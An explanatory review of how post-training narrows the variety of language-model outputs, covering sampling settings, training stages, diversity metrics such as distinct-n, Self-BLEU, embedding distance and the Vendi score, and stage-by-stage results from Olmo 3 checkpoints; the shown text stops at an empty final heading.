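# Output Diversity and Usefulness in Base and Aligned Language Models

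## What is being compared when a base and an aligned model answer the same prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a document's opening, and software draws one of them. Developers train the model in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents, and the result is a base model. Post-training covers all later training and usually produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and gives answers that people prefer. Public chatbots are aligned models.

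When a base model and an aligned model each answer the same open-ended request many times, the base model's texts vary widely and many of them are poor, while the aligned model's are much better and much more alike. Researchers use the terms "diversity collapse" and "mode collapse" for a large loss of variety during training. They disagree about whether the lost variety was worth having, partly because they compare different things under the same name.

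### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the answer, then for every token as the second, given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

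For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over texts, and each answer is one draw from it, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A different token early on can change everything after it.

Temperature, T, is one of two settings that change the probabilities of the tokens a model can produce next. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 32% and 8%. At temperature 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 77%, 22% and 1%, and at 2 they become about 48%, 35% and 17%. When the temperature is close to zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

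The other setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and draws only from those. With p at 0.9, the 8% token in the example drops out and the other two rise to 65% and 35%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method because improbable tokens are unreliable. Each is rarely drawn, but a long text takes hundreds of draws, and one bad token can derail what follows.

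Any reported gap in variety is therefore measured at particular settings, which differ from study to study. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at temperature 1. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used 0.5, which makes any model look more uniform. Some commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, the model ignores custom temperature and top-p values. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports the same for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Experiments that vary the temperature need models that still allow it, typically ones whose weights anyone can download.

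### What each stage trains a model to do

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token of an existing document. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so a model predicts best by matching that variety, giving each continuation a probability roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. Pretraining doesn't specifically train the model to answer questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, another question, a complaint or an advertisement.

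Recent base models are trained on more than raw web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with a heavier share of mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The developers included instructions and worked-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. They still call the result a base model, but it is already partway to being an assistant, much more so than the 2023 LLaMA model that Kirk and colleagues used.

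Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it now trains on example prompts paired with answers and is scored only on the answers. For a summarising model, Kirk and colleagues used about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries. How varied the model's outputs are after SFT depends on whose answers it learns to imitate. The instruction-following model in the same study learned only from answers by one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

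Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which answer is better instead of examples to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt (about 64,000 pairs in the summarising experiment), and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty helps keep the model close to its SFT version by lowering the score as it moves away. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

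Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the trial and error but replaces the learned score with a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The standard forms of RLHF and RLVR score each answer separately, so a correct answer that repeats the previous one scores as high as a correct answer that uses a different method.

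Developers train "aligned" models in different ways. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints they have released from different stages of training. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage after it. One branch of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. Comparing only the base and final models can show that variety fell, but identifying the stage where it fell requires the intermediate checkpoints.

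### Five answers to one prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, printed what the two versions of one model, Llama-3-8B, returned for the prompt "Name one reputed job." These are the first five samples from each, in condensed form:

| Sample | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A story about a film actress who hires a boy, followed by new questions with rambling answers | Data scientist |
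| 2 | "You are a helpful assistant", then secretary, clerk, employee | Data scientist, with a paragraph on skills and pay |
| 3 | Dentist and lawyer, then "Section D" of an English exam | Data scientist, with an average US salary |
| 4 | "I am a Manager at the Hertz Corporation." | Data scientist, with a range of salaries |
| 5 | Jobs in the food industry and the United Nations, then a student's aims in life | Data scientist, with remarks on demand |

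The next aligned answer was "pilot", and all ten that Wang and colleagues show name one of those two jobs, never doctor, judge or professor. The base model's later answers include a list of twenty occupations, from doorman to taxi driver, and a pair of jobs followed by a muddled passage about electrical wires.

The base model's digressions are what we would expect from pretraining. "Name one reputed job" reads like a line from a school worksheet, and the model continues the worksheet. When a longer prompt asks for a description of a dystopian food named Soylent Bugs, none of the three published base samples describes it. They are notes for a role-playing game, comments on somebody's class project and a passage about alchemists. All three aligned samples describe the food, and all begin with "The infamous Soylent Bugs."

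These examples are not unusual. Wang and colleagues took ten samples from each model for each of a set of open-ended user requests and grouped the answers by meaning. The base model averaged 8.13 distinct groups per request, and the aligned model averaged 2.58. A reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the aligned model's 7.62. The number of groups does not account for quality, so an exam sheet can increase it as easily as a new job title can.

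The wording of the request also matters, and much more for the base model. An aligned model can take the question as a user's message, but a base model needs a document in which an answer would come next. Lake and colleagues supplied one by putting the question under a query heading and adding an answer heading after it. Asked this way whether Pluto is a planet, Llama 2's base version replied in one sentence that it is not. The chat version wrote several paragraphs on the definition and the debate around it.

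Weaker scaffolding can leave hardly any usable answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) had base models choose between set options. The models put about 90% of their probability on tokens that expressed a valid choice when the prompt ended in a structured data format, compared with less than 10% when the ending was unstructured. But scaffolding can also narrow the output. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that when base models complete metaphors, a few familiar examples or an assistant-style opening such as "Sure!" can make their answers converge much as an aligned model's do. Because a base model's variety depends on the prompt format, a comparison that leaves the format out is hard to interpret.

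### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and across models

The table above shows within-prompt diversity, or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. The argument over base and aligned models is mainly about this kind of diversity. "Diversity" also often refers to two other quantities.

Diversity among answers to the same prompt is different from diversity across prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both on the same models, drawing 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. For within-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they scored the first answers to all the inputs together. RLHF substantially reduced within-prompt diversity compared with SFT. It reduced across-prompt diversity less, and only on some measures. A model that always gives the same correct capital for each country has no within-prompt diversity,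 yet its answers differ from country to country. Conversely, a model might write in one recognisable style whatever the subject, which only a comparison across prompts would reveal.

Variety can also be measured across models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They distinguish repetition within a model from similarity between models, and found plenty of both. If different companies' products return the same ideas, asking several of them does not help a user who wants alternatives.

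Pooling the answers blurs the distinction again. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put nearly the same request to 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of 750 answers compared time to a river, with a long tail of rarer images such as a pickpocket or a glacier. The tail came largely from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer, so it does not show that any user could get this variety by asking again. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Because all 15 are finished commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the comparison cannot show how much of their similarity post-training caused.

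### What "useful" can mean

Variety is not desirable for every request. Lake and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem, where the ideal model returns the one correct answer rather than a range of wrong ones. When a request allows many good answers, people mean at least three different things when they call a model's output useful.

The least demanding standard is that each answer be good. This is enough for someone who asks once and reads one reply. A model that answers "data scientist" ten times out of ten meets this standard every time.

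A stronger demand is that the set of answers cover the good options. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this valid output coverage. Their examples are story writing, where a user picks the most interesting draft, and hypothesis generation, where a scientist may want to test every candidate. Validity matters as much as variety here, and *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* includes both in its definition by counting only variety among outputs that pass a quality threshold. By that rule, most of the base model's answers in the table would count for little. A single long answer can also provide coverage by setting out several options. Lake and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the range of views that a society treats as reasonable, and contrast it with distributional pluralism, where the variety appears only across samples.

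The third demand is that the spread of answers match a target, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional alignment. A simulated die should land on each face about a sixth of the time, and a model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce their disagreements in the right proportions. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* considers using simulated "populations" in this way to replace human subjects in psychology or political science. A base model's wide spread does not guarantee a match, because the distribution of text on the web differs from the distribution of opinion in any particular population.

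These demands can conflict. If 90% of a population answers yes to a question, 10% answers no, and both answers are defensible, a model that always says yes satisfies the first demand. Coverage requires it to say no sometimes, and matching the population requires it to say no about 10% of the time. An even split would cover both answers but badly misrepresent the population. A claim that alignment made a model more or less useful therefore needs to specify which demand it is about.

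*The Alignment Tax* (2026) holds that a base model's varied answers are meaningful and reflect real diversity in what the model has learned. On this view, alignment suppresses that variety in favour of consistent, safe answers. Lake and colleagues disagree, holding that alignment removes mostly errors and irrelevance, and gathers the useful content of many base-model answers into a single longer one.

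## How is the diversity of a set of outputs measured?

Most researchers draw K outputs for each prompt, compute a diversity score for the set, and average the scores over many prompts. The common scores are quality-blind, meaning that a bad output counts the same as a good one. They use different criteria for treating two outputs as the same, so one score can show a loss of diversity where another shows a gain.

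### Repeated words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Distinct-n, long the standard score for dialogue systems, pools all the outputs in a set and computes

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

If three answers are "data scientist", "data scientist" and "pilot", and each word is one token, the set has three different tokens out of five, so distinct-1 is 0.6.

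Longer texts get lower scores because common words keep coming back. Psychologists met the same problem in children's speech, where the ratio falls the more a child says, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides by the number of different tokens one would expect in random text of the same length. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and a text consists of C random draws from it. The chance that every draw misses a given token is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so with N different tokens in the real text:

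EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Liu and colleagues compared both scores with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. Using EAD raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. On Twitter text, EAD still fell as texts got longer. EAD also corrects very little in small sets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and ten answers of 100 tokens each, its denominator is about 995 instead of 1,000, so EAD and distinct-1 are almost equal. The denominator assumes that tokens are drawn at random, but real text reuses words like "the" much sooner than random draws would.

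Self-BLEU compares outputs with each other instead of pooling them. BLEU is a score from machine translation, based on the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a human reference translation. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references:

Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(oᵢ, oⱼ) over all pairs of different outputs

A high Self-BLEU score means the outputs repeat each other, so researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU. File compression also estimates this repetition and takes less compute. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends compressing the pooled outputs with gzip and dividing the original size by the compressed size. Repeated strings make a file shrink more, so a higher ratio means more repetition.

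### Similar meanings

An encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give a general recipe for turning any such similarity into a diversity score, which is to average it over all pairs and reverse the sign. Adding 1 gives the mean pairwise distance:

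D = 1 − [2 ÷ (K(K − 1))] × (sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs)

Word-based and meaning-based scores can move in opposite directions on the same outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled stories from the Olmo 3 base model and from Think, its reasoning version. EAD, which is word-based, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the mean embedding distance, which is meaning-based, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that Think's stories vary in wording but have much the same content. Repetition within single stories may also have lowered the base model's EAD. Because EAD pools the outputs, a story that gets stuck repeating one phrase lowers the score even if it resembles no other story in the set.

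Answers can also be on the same topic and disagree. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, ran an NLI classifier on every pair of replies in both directions. They added 1 for each contradiction, subtracted 1 for each entailment and ignored neutral pairs. A set with two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment therefore scores 1. Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts:

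s(i, j) = P(entailment) − P(contradiction), averaged over both directions

D(NLI) = 1 − average of s over all pairs

The NLI score is near 0 when the outputs entail each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments. But some contradictions are mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from writing out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 18% and the NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while embedding distance did not change. They attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers.

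### Counting ideas

A more direct approach is to group outputs that give essentially the same answer, then count the groups. Wang and colleagues counted answers from base and aligned models this way. The result is easy to understand, but the method requires deciding which answers count as the same. The benchmark NoveltyBench uses a trained classifier with 79% accuracy for this. A classifier's decisions may also be inconsistent, because it can match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

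A plain count of groups also ignores their sizes. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) accounts for how responses are spread over the groups, which matters because the spread is often very uneven. Almost half the responses in a standard dialogue dataset fell into its five most frequent groups, and responses in these groups tended to be dull.

The Vendi score gives an effective number of ideas without any sorting. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the principle from ecology. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of 10, while one with ten species where a single species makes up nearly all the trees is only a little above 1. To calculate the score for K outputs:

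1. Make a K × K table of the similarities between outputs, with 1 on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by K.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_K. These are never negative, and they add up to 1.
4. Compute Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

The Vendi score uses the eigenvalues in place of the species' shares. If the outputs form groups, with identical outputs within each group and unrelated outputs across groups, each nonzero eigenvalue equals one group's share of the outputs. In other cases, the score is still between 1 and K. Since researchers usually fill the table with embedding similarities, the Vendi score and the mean pairwise distance are often computed from the same data. Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

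### A worked example

Suppose ten answers to "Name one reputed job" contain four ideas: doctor (four answers), pilot (three), judge (two) and professor (one). In this example, answers with the same idea count as identical, and answers with different ideas count as unrelated.

Ten answers make 45 pairs. Six pairs share "doctor", three share "pilot" and one shares "judge", which leaves 35 pairs with different ideas. The mean pairwise distance is 35/45, or about 0.78. For the Vendi score, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy, the sum in the exponent, is 1.28, and exp(1.28) is about 3.6, so the set is about as diverse as one with 3.6 equally common ideas.

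| Ten outputs | Groups | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two ideas, split 5-5 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Four ideas, split 7-1-1-1 | 4 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| Four ideas, split 4-3-2-1 | 4 | 0.78 | 3.6 |
| Five ideas, two outputs each | 5 | 0.89 | 5.0 |
| Ten different good ideas | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten unrelated strings of gibberish | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The measures give different results even in this artificial case. The 5-5 split is slightly more diverse than 7-1-1-1 by mean distance but clearly less diverse by Vendi score. Going from five ideas to ten doubles the Vendi score but raises the mean distance by only 0.11. Friedman and Dieng consider it a serious weakness of averages that they become less sensitive as diversity grows.

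How much weight to give rare ideas is a matter of choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, called the order, that controls this weight. The 4-3-2-1 set scores about 3.8 at order 0.5, which gives rare ideas more weight, and 2.5 at infinite order, where only the largest group affects the score.

The last two rows of the table are identical because none of these measures contains a term for quality. A real encoder might encode strings of gibberish as somewhat similar, so their scores could be below the maximum, but they could still easily exceed those of the 4-3-2-1 set. Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score should be used alongside a quality metric.

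### Agreement with human judgement

In the first of two tests of diversity scores, Tevet and Berant had language models write sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked whether each score rose with the temperature. Distinct-n did best on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human raters.

The second test separated content from wording. Paid writers gave five responses that were as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Asked "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a writer might answer "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" in the first set, and find five ways to say "not much" in the second. These are the correlations between each score and the kind of set:

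| Measure | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Stasaski and Hearst's best NLI score reached 0.62 on the dialogue replies, about the same as the scores for embeddings and people. Together, the two tests suggest that temperature mainly changes wording. Given these results, a gap in distinct n-grams is weak evidence that a base model produces more ideas than an aligned one.

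In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but poor. Tevet and Berant therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. This makes sense for testing a score that ignores quality, but the benchmark doesn't capture people's natural tendency to let quality affect their judgments of diversity. The writers' responses were also short and competent, very unlike the long, rambling text of a base model.

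### What happens when quality is low

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) included bad text as well as good. The task was to write four sensible sentences that all use the same few words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". The good sets were either ordinary model outputs or mixtures of outputs and paraphrases. The bad sets contained nonsense, sentences with their nouns swapped around, or sentences with their words in random order. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, rated each set's diversity. When asked instead to pick the more diverse of two sets, it had chosen the second 87% of the time. Five trained annotators agreed with the preferences from its ratings in 80.6% of comparisons on average, a figure that covers only good sets.

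Zhang and colleagues then checked how often each score agreed with the judge on which of two sets was more diverse, comparing good sets only with good sets and bad sets only with bad sets. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed 73.5% of the time on good sets but only 27.6% on bad ones, well below the 50% expected by chance. A Vendi score based on embeddings agreed 80.2% and 81.1% of the time. Shuffling probably explains much of the difference. Putting all the words in random order destroys shared phrases, which raised 1 − Self-BLEU from 80% to 97%, while the judge had instructions not to count nonsense as diversity.

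The meaning-based scores are more reliable here only in that they rank bad sets much as the judge does. Bad text can still score higher than good text. Mean embedding distance was 0.42 for the nonsensical outputs and 0.27 for the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity should not be evaluated without considering quality.

Diversity scores can also be misleading when the text is fluent. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares generated teaching material with material by human experts and finds that prompting for diversity and post-training could each improve diversity scores while concentrating the outputs further in teaching practices that were already overrepresented. General-purpose scores miss this because they don't classify outputs by teaching practice. Karouzos and colleagues similarly caution that, on contested questions, their measures can detect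 that outputs have narrowed but not which perspectives have disappeared.

### A score that tries to discount incoherence

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose progressive conditional surprise. A separate base model processes the responses one after another, and the researchers record how improbable it finds each one given the prompt and the earlier responses:

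aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | prompt, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) ÷ length of rₖ in bytes

If the responses keep repeating one idea, the later ones become easy to predict and the value drops. The researchers average over many random orders and take the last value, aₙ. On its own, aₙ would favour random characters, which stay unpredictable however many come before. They therefore multiply it by a coherence term:

D = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

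Here h is the average surprise per byte when the model scores each response separately. Text to which the model assigns a low probability per byte has a high h and so a low C.

The discount works on pure noise but not on partly broken text. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the scoring model, sets of random characters scored 0.05 and sets of paraphrases 0.09. Sets with several kinds of coherent text, such as a recipe, a poem and code, scored 0.19, but similar sets with scrambled words scored 0.29, and mixtures of coherent and incoherent responses scored 0.41. Mixtures are the most important case for base models, whose outputs often include both kinds of response.

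C also measures whether a text is plausible, not whether it answers the request. More exam questions are a plausible continuation of "Name one reputed job" under a base model, so their C score would probably be only slightly lower.

On an enlarged version of Tevet and Berant's benchmark, the new score classified at best 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings. Khoriaty and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results on that benchmark, so even 84.6% may overstate the score's accuracy. Effective semantic diversity handles bad outputs more bluntly, by removing them before counting.

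### Length, format and number of samples

Even a good score can mislead if the two models' outputs differ in other ways, such as length. A chat model may write paragraphs where its base version writes a sentence. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares six models' summaries of 500 news articles. The longest summaries, averaging 133 words, were the least diverse on most scores. Whole articles by human journalists also looked more repetitive than the first three sentences of the same articles. Length strongly affected scores based on counting different words, but it affected Self-BLEU much less.

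Cutting every text to the same length makes the scores comparable, but it changes what they measure. Khoriaty and colleagues did this for responses from four training stages of OLMo 2 and dropped any prompt whose shared length was under 50 bytes, which removed 61 of their 100 NoveltyBench prompts. Such a rule is most likely to remove prompts with very short answers, where a collapse onto one answer is easiest to see. Cutting also leaves only the openings of longer answers, and an aligned model may open every answer the same way, as with "The infamous Soylent Bugs." However, Karouzos and colleagues report that length does not explain how their Olmo 3 models rank for diversity.

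Prompt format is harder to equalise. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts and put the aligned models' prompts inside a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where a user's message begins and ends. People normally use each model this way, but the measured gap in diversity then combines the effects of training and the template. Karouzos and colleagues cite a finding by Yun and colleagues that chat templates themselves cause diversity to collapse.

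The researcher also has to decide where an answer ends. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so their results describe only final answers. The choice is less clear with a base model. One Llama-3-8B sample drifts from dentist and lawyer into an English exam. If the researcher scores the whole sample, it differs from the others largely because of the exam. If the researcher cuts it after the first line, the score measures differences between the jobs.

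The measured diversity gap between a base model and an aligned model can depend on the number of samples. For example, an aligned model might have four ideas, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a base model might have 100 equally likely ones. Ten samples from each would contain on average 3.5 different ideas from the aligned model and 9.6 from the base model, a little under three times as many. With 50 samples, the averages would be 4.0 and 39.5, almost ten times as many. Wang and colleagues used 10 samples per prompt, and Jiang and colleagues used 50.

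Some diversity measures depend on the number of outputs in the set. The Vendi score can never exceed that number, and distinct-n tends to fall as more outputs are added. The mean pairwise distance has the same expected value for any number of outputs, although a small set gives a noisier estimate.

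## How much variety is lost after pretraining, and at which stage?

In 2022, a researcher who writes as janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. When janus repeatedly asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer. It gave many of its tokens a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely. janus described this in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, borrowing the term "mode collapse" from an older kind of generative model with a similar problem.

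Random numbers made a cleaner test, because every answer should be equally likely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between 10% and 70%. The model might have been imitating people, who are also bad at making up random numbers, so janus tried prompts in which somebody reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still gave too much probability to the highest number.

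Raising the temperature didn't bring the variety back. At 1.4 the replies about bugs barely changed. At 1.9 they stayed close to the usual template at first, but soon broke down into random words. janus also rewrote the second sentence of one reply to say that people who believe in bugs mistake shadows for substance, and the model still ended with the same closing sentence, word for word. Some prompts did avoid the loss of variety. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers more evenly than davinci did.

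One commenter thought that some of this was intentional. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, its developers want it to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest. But the commenter doubted that text-davinci-002 could do this, and expected it to answer "Yes" every time.

### Which training was to blame?

janus first blamed RLHF, in the post's original title as well as its text. Then several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* summarises the documentation that OpenAI released afterwards. The company had used supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations by people and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7.

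RLHF may still have been an indirect cause. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had told another commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples, if any, from base models. If RLHF had narrowed some of those earlier models, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced the narrowness. The case therefore shows that a model can be narrow without any RLHF of its own, but not which training stage first caused the narrowness.

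janus also had an anecdote about RLHF itself. OpenAI had once trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever the prompt, its text ended up at a wedding party. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* pointed the other way, with more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models that had gone through RLHF, and some cases in which RLHF models spread their probability more widely than base models. A commenter on that post was unconvinced. ChatGPT kept writing rhyming poems after instructions not to, the commenter said, while davinci and text-davinci-002 wrote other kinds with ease. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument with these models, because they didn't know what data OpenAI had trained them on.

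Kirk and colleagues made a controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF models trained from the same LLaMA base model. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's outputs with reference answers, on inputs similar to the training data and on inputs that differed from it. For example, models trained to summarise Reddit posts were also tested on news articles. RLHF outperformed SFT on both kinds of input and generalised better as the test inputs moved further from the training data. But RLHF also reduced within-prompt diversity, so Kirk and colleagues see a tradeoff between generalisation and diversity. They leave open whether it is fundamental or a defect of current methods.

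But their comparison starts from the SFT model, so it leaves out any variety that SFT had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues measured the effect of each training step. They distinguished the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the differences between its whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Other researchers attributed the loss in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning problems to SFT. These studies used different models, data and tasks, so their findings may all be correct.

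### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers released the training data and the model from after each training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and checkpoints from three lines of training that start from it.

Think, the reasoning line, was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and finally with RLVR. The Instruct line went through the same three stages but answers directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples left out the reasoning and included function calls. They came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six checkpoints, trained with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a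 general mixture.

Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested topics. The table below shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
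|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so 16 answers from either finished model were about as varied as a set split evenly between two ideas. Even the base model's 3.4 is low for 16 answers, so some of the narrowness may come from pretraining.

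The loss of variety differs a lot by task. For stories, the number of effective ideas fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. School mathematics started lower, at 2.1, and fell to 1.3 in Think and 1.5 in Instruct. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and their share depends on the task.

The sampling settings don't explain the loss. Olmo's developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, and its mean distance was 0.37 at the recommended settings, compared with 0.32 at the settings used for every checkpoint. Using the same settings throughout therefore slightly understates the loss compared with running each model as its developers recommend.

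### SFT can restore variety

The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's own SFT reduced that loss to the 38% shown in the table. On one-sentence news summaries, the mean distance rose from 0.09 to 0.28, against 0.45 for the base model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 0.12 to 0.33, close to the base model's 0.35. But on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, it fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

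Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They argue that two teacher models with similar training write similar answers, so a model that learns to imitate them also produces a narrow range of answers, and that a wider range of sources restores variety. This explanation is reasonable, but the two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers. Only one contains reasoning, and only one includes function calls. Nobody trained two otherwise identical models, one on answers from two teachers and the other on answers from ten. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to draw SFT data from many models. This advice is sensible but untested, and they list direct tests of the data as future work.

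On average, DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 23% and Think's by only 4%, probably because Think had little variety left. Some tasks differed greatly from these averages, in both directions. On school mathematics, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21% of the base value, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. On CRUXEval, where the model must work out what a piece of code returns, SFT left Instruct only 9% below the base model, and DPO removed another 63%. Even within the Instruct line, no single stage accounts for the whole loss.

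Both lines end with similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determines when and how sharply variety disappears, but not how much is left. I am less confident than they are in the claim about how much is left.

The two lines aren't independent, since Instruct's training included Think's SFT and both finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Which line kept more of the base model's variety depended on the task. On school mathematics, Think kept 30% and Instruct 45%, while on WildBench Think kept 52% and Instruct 35%.

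### Why RL-Zero kept its variety

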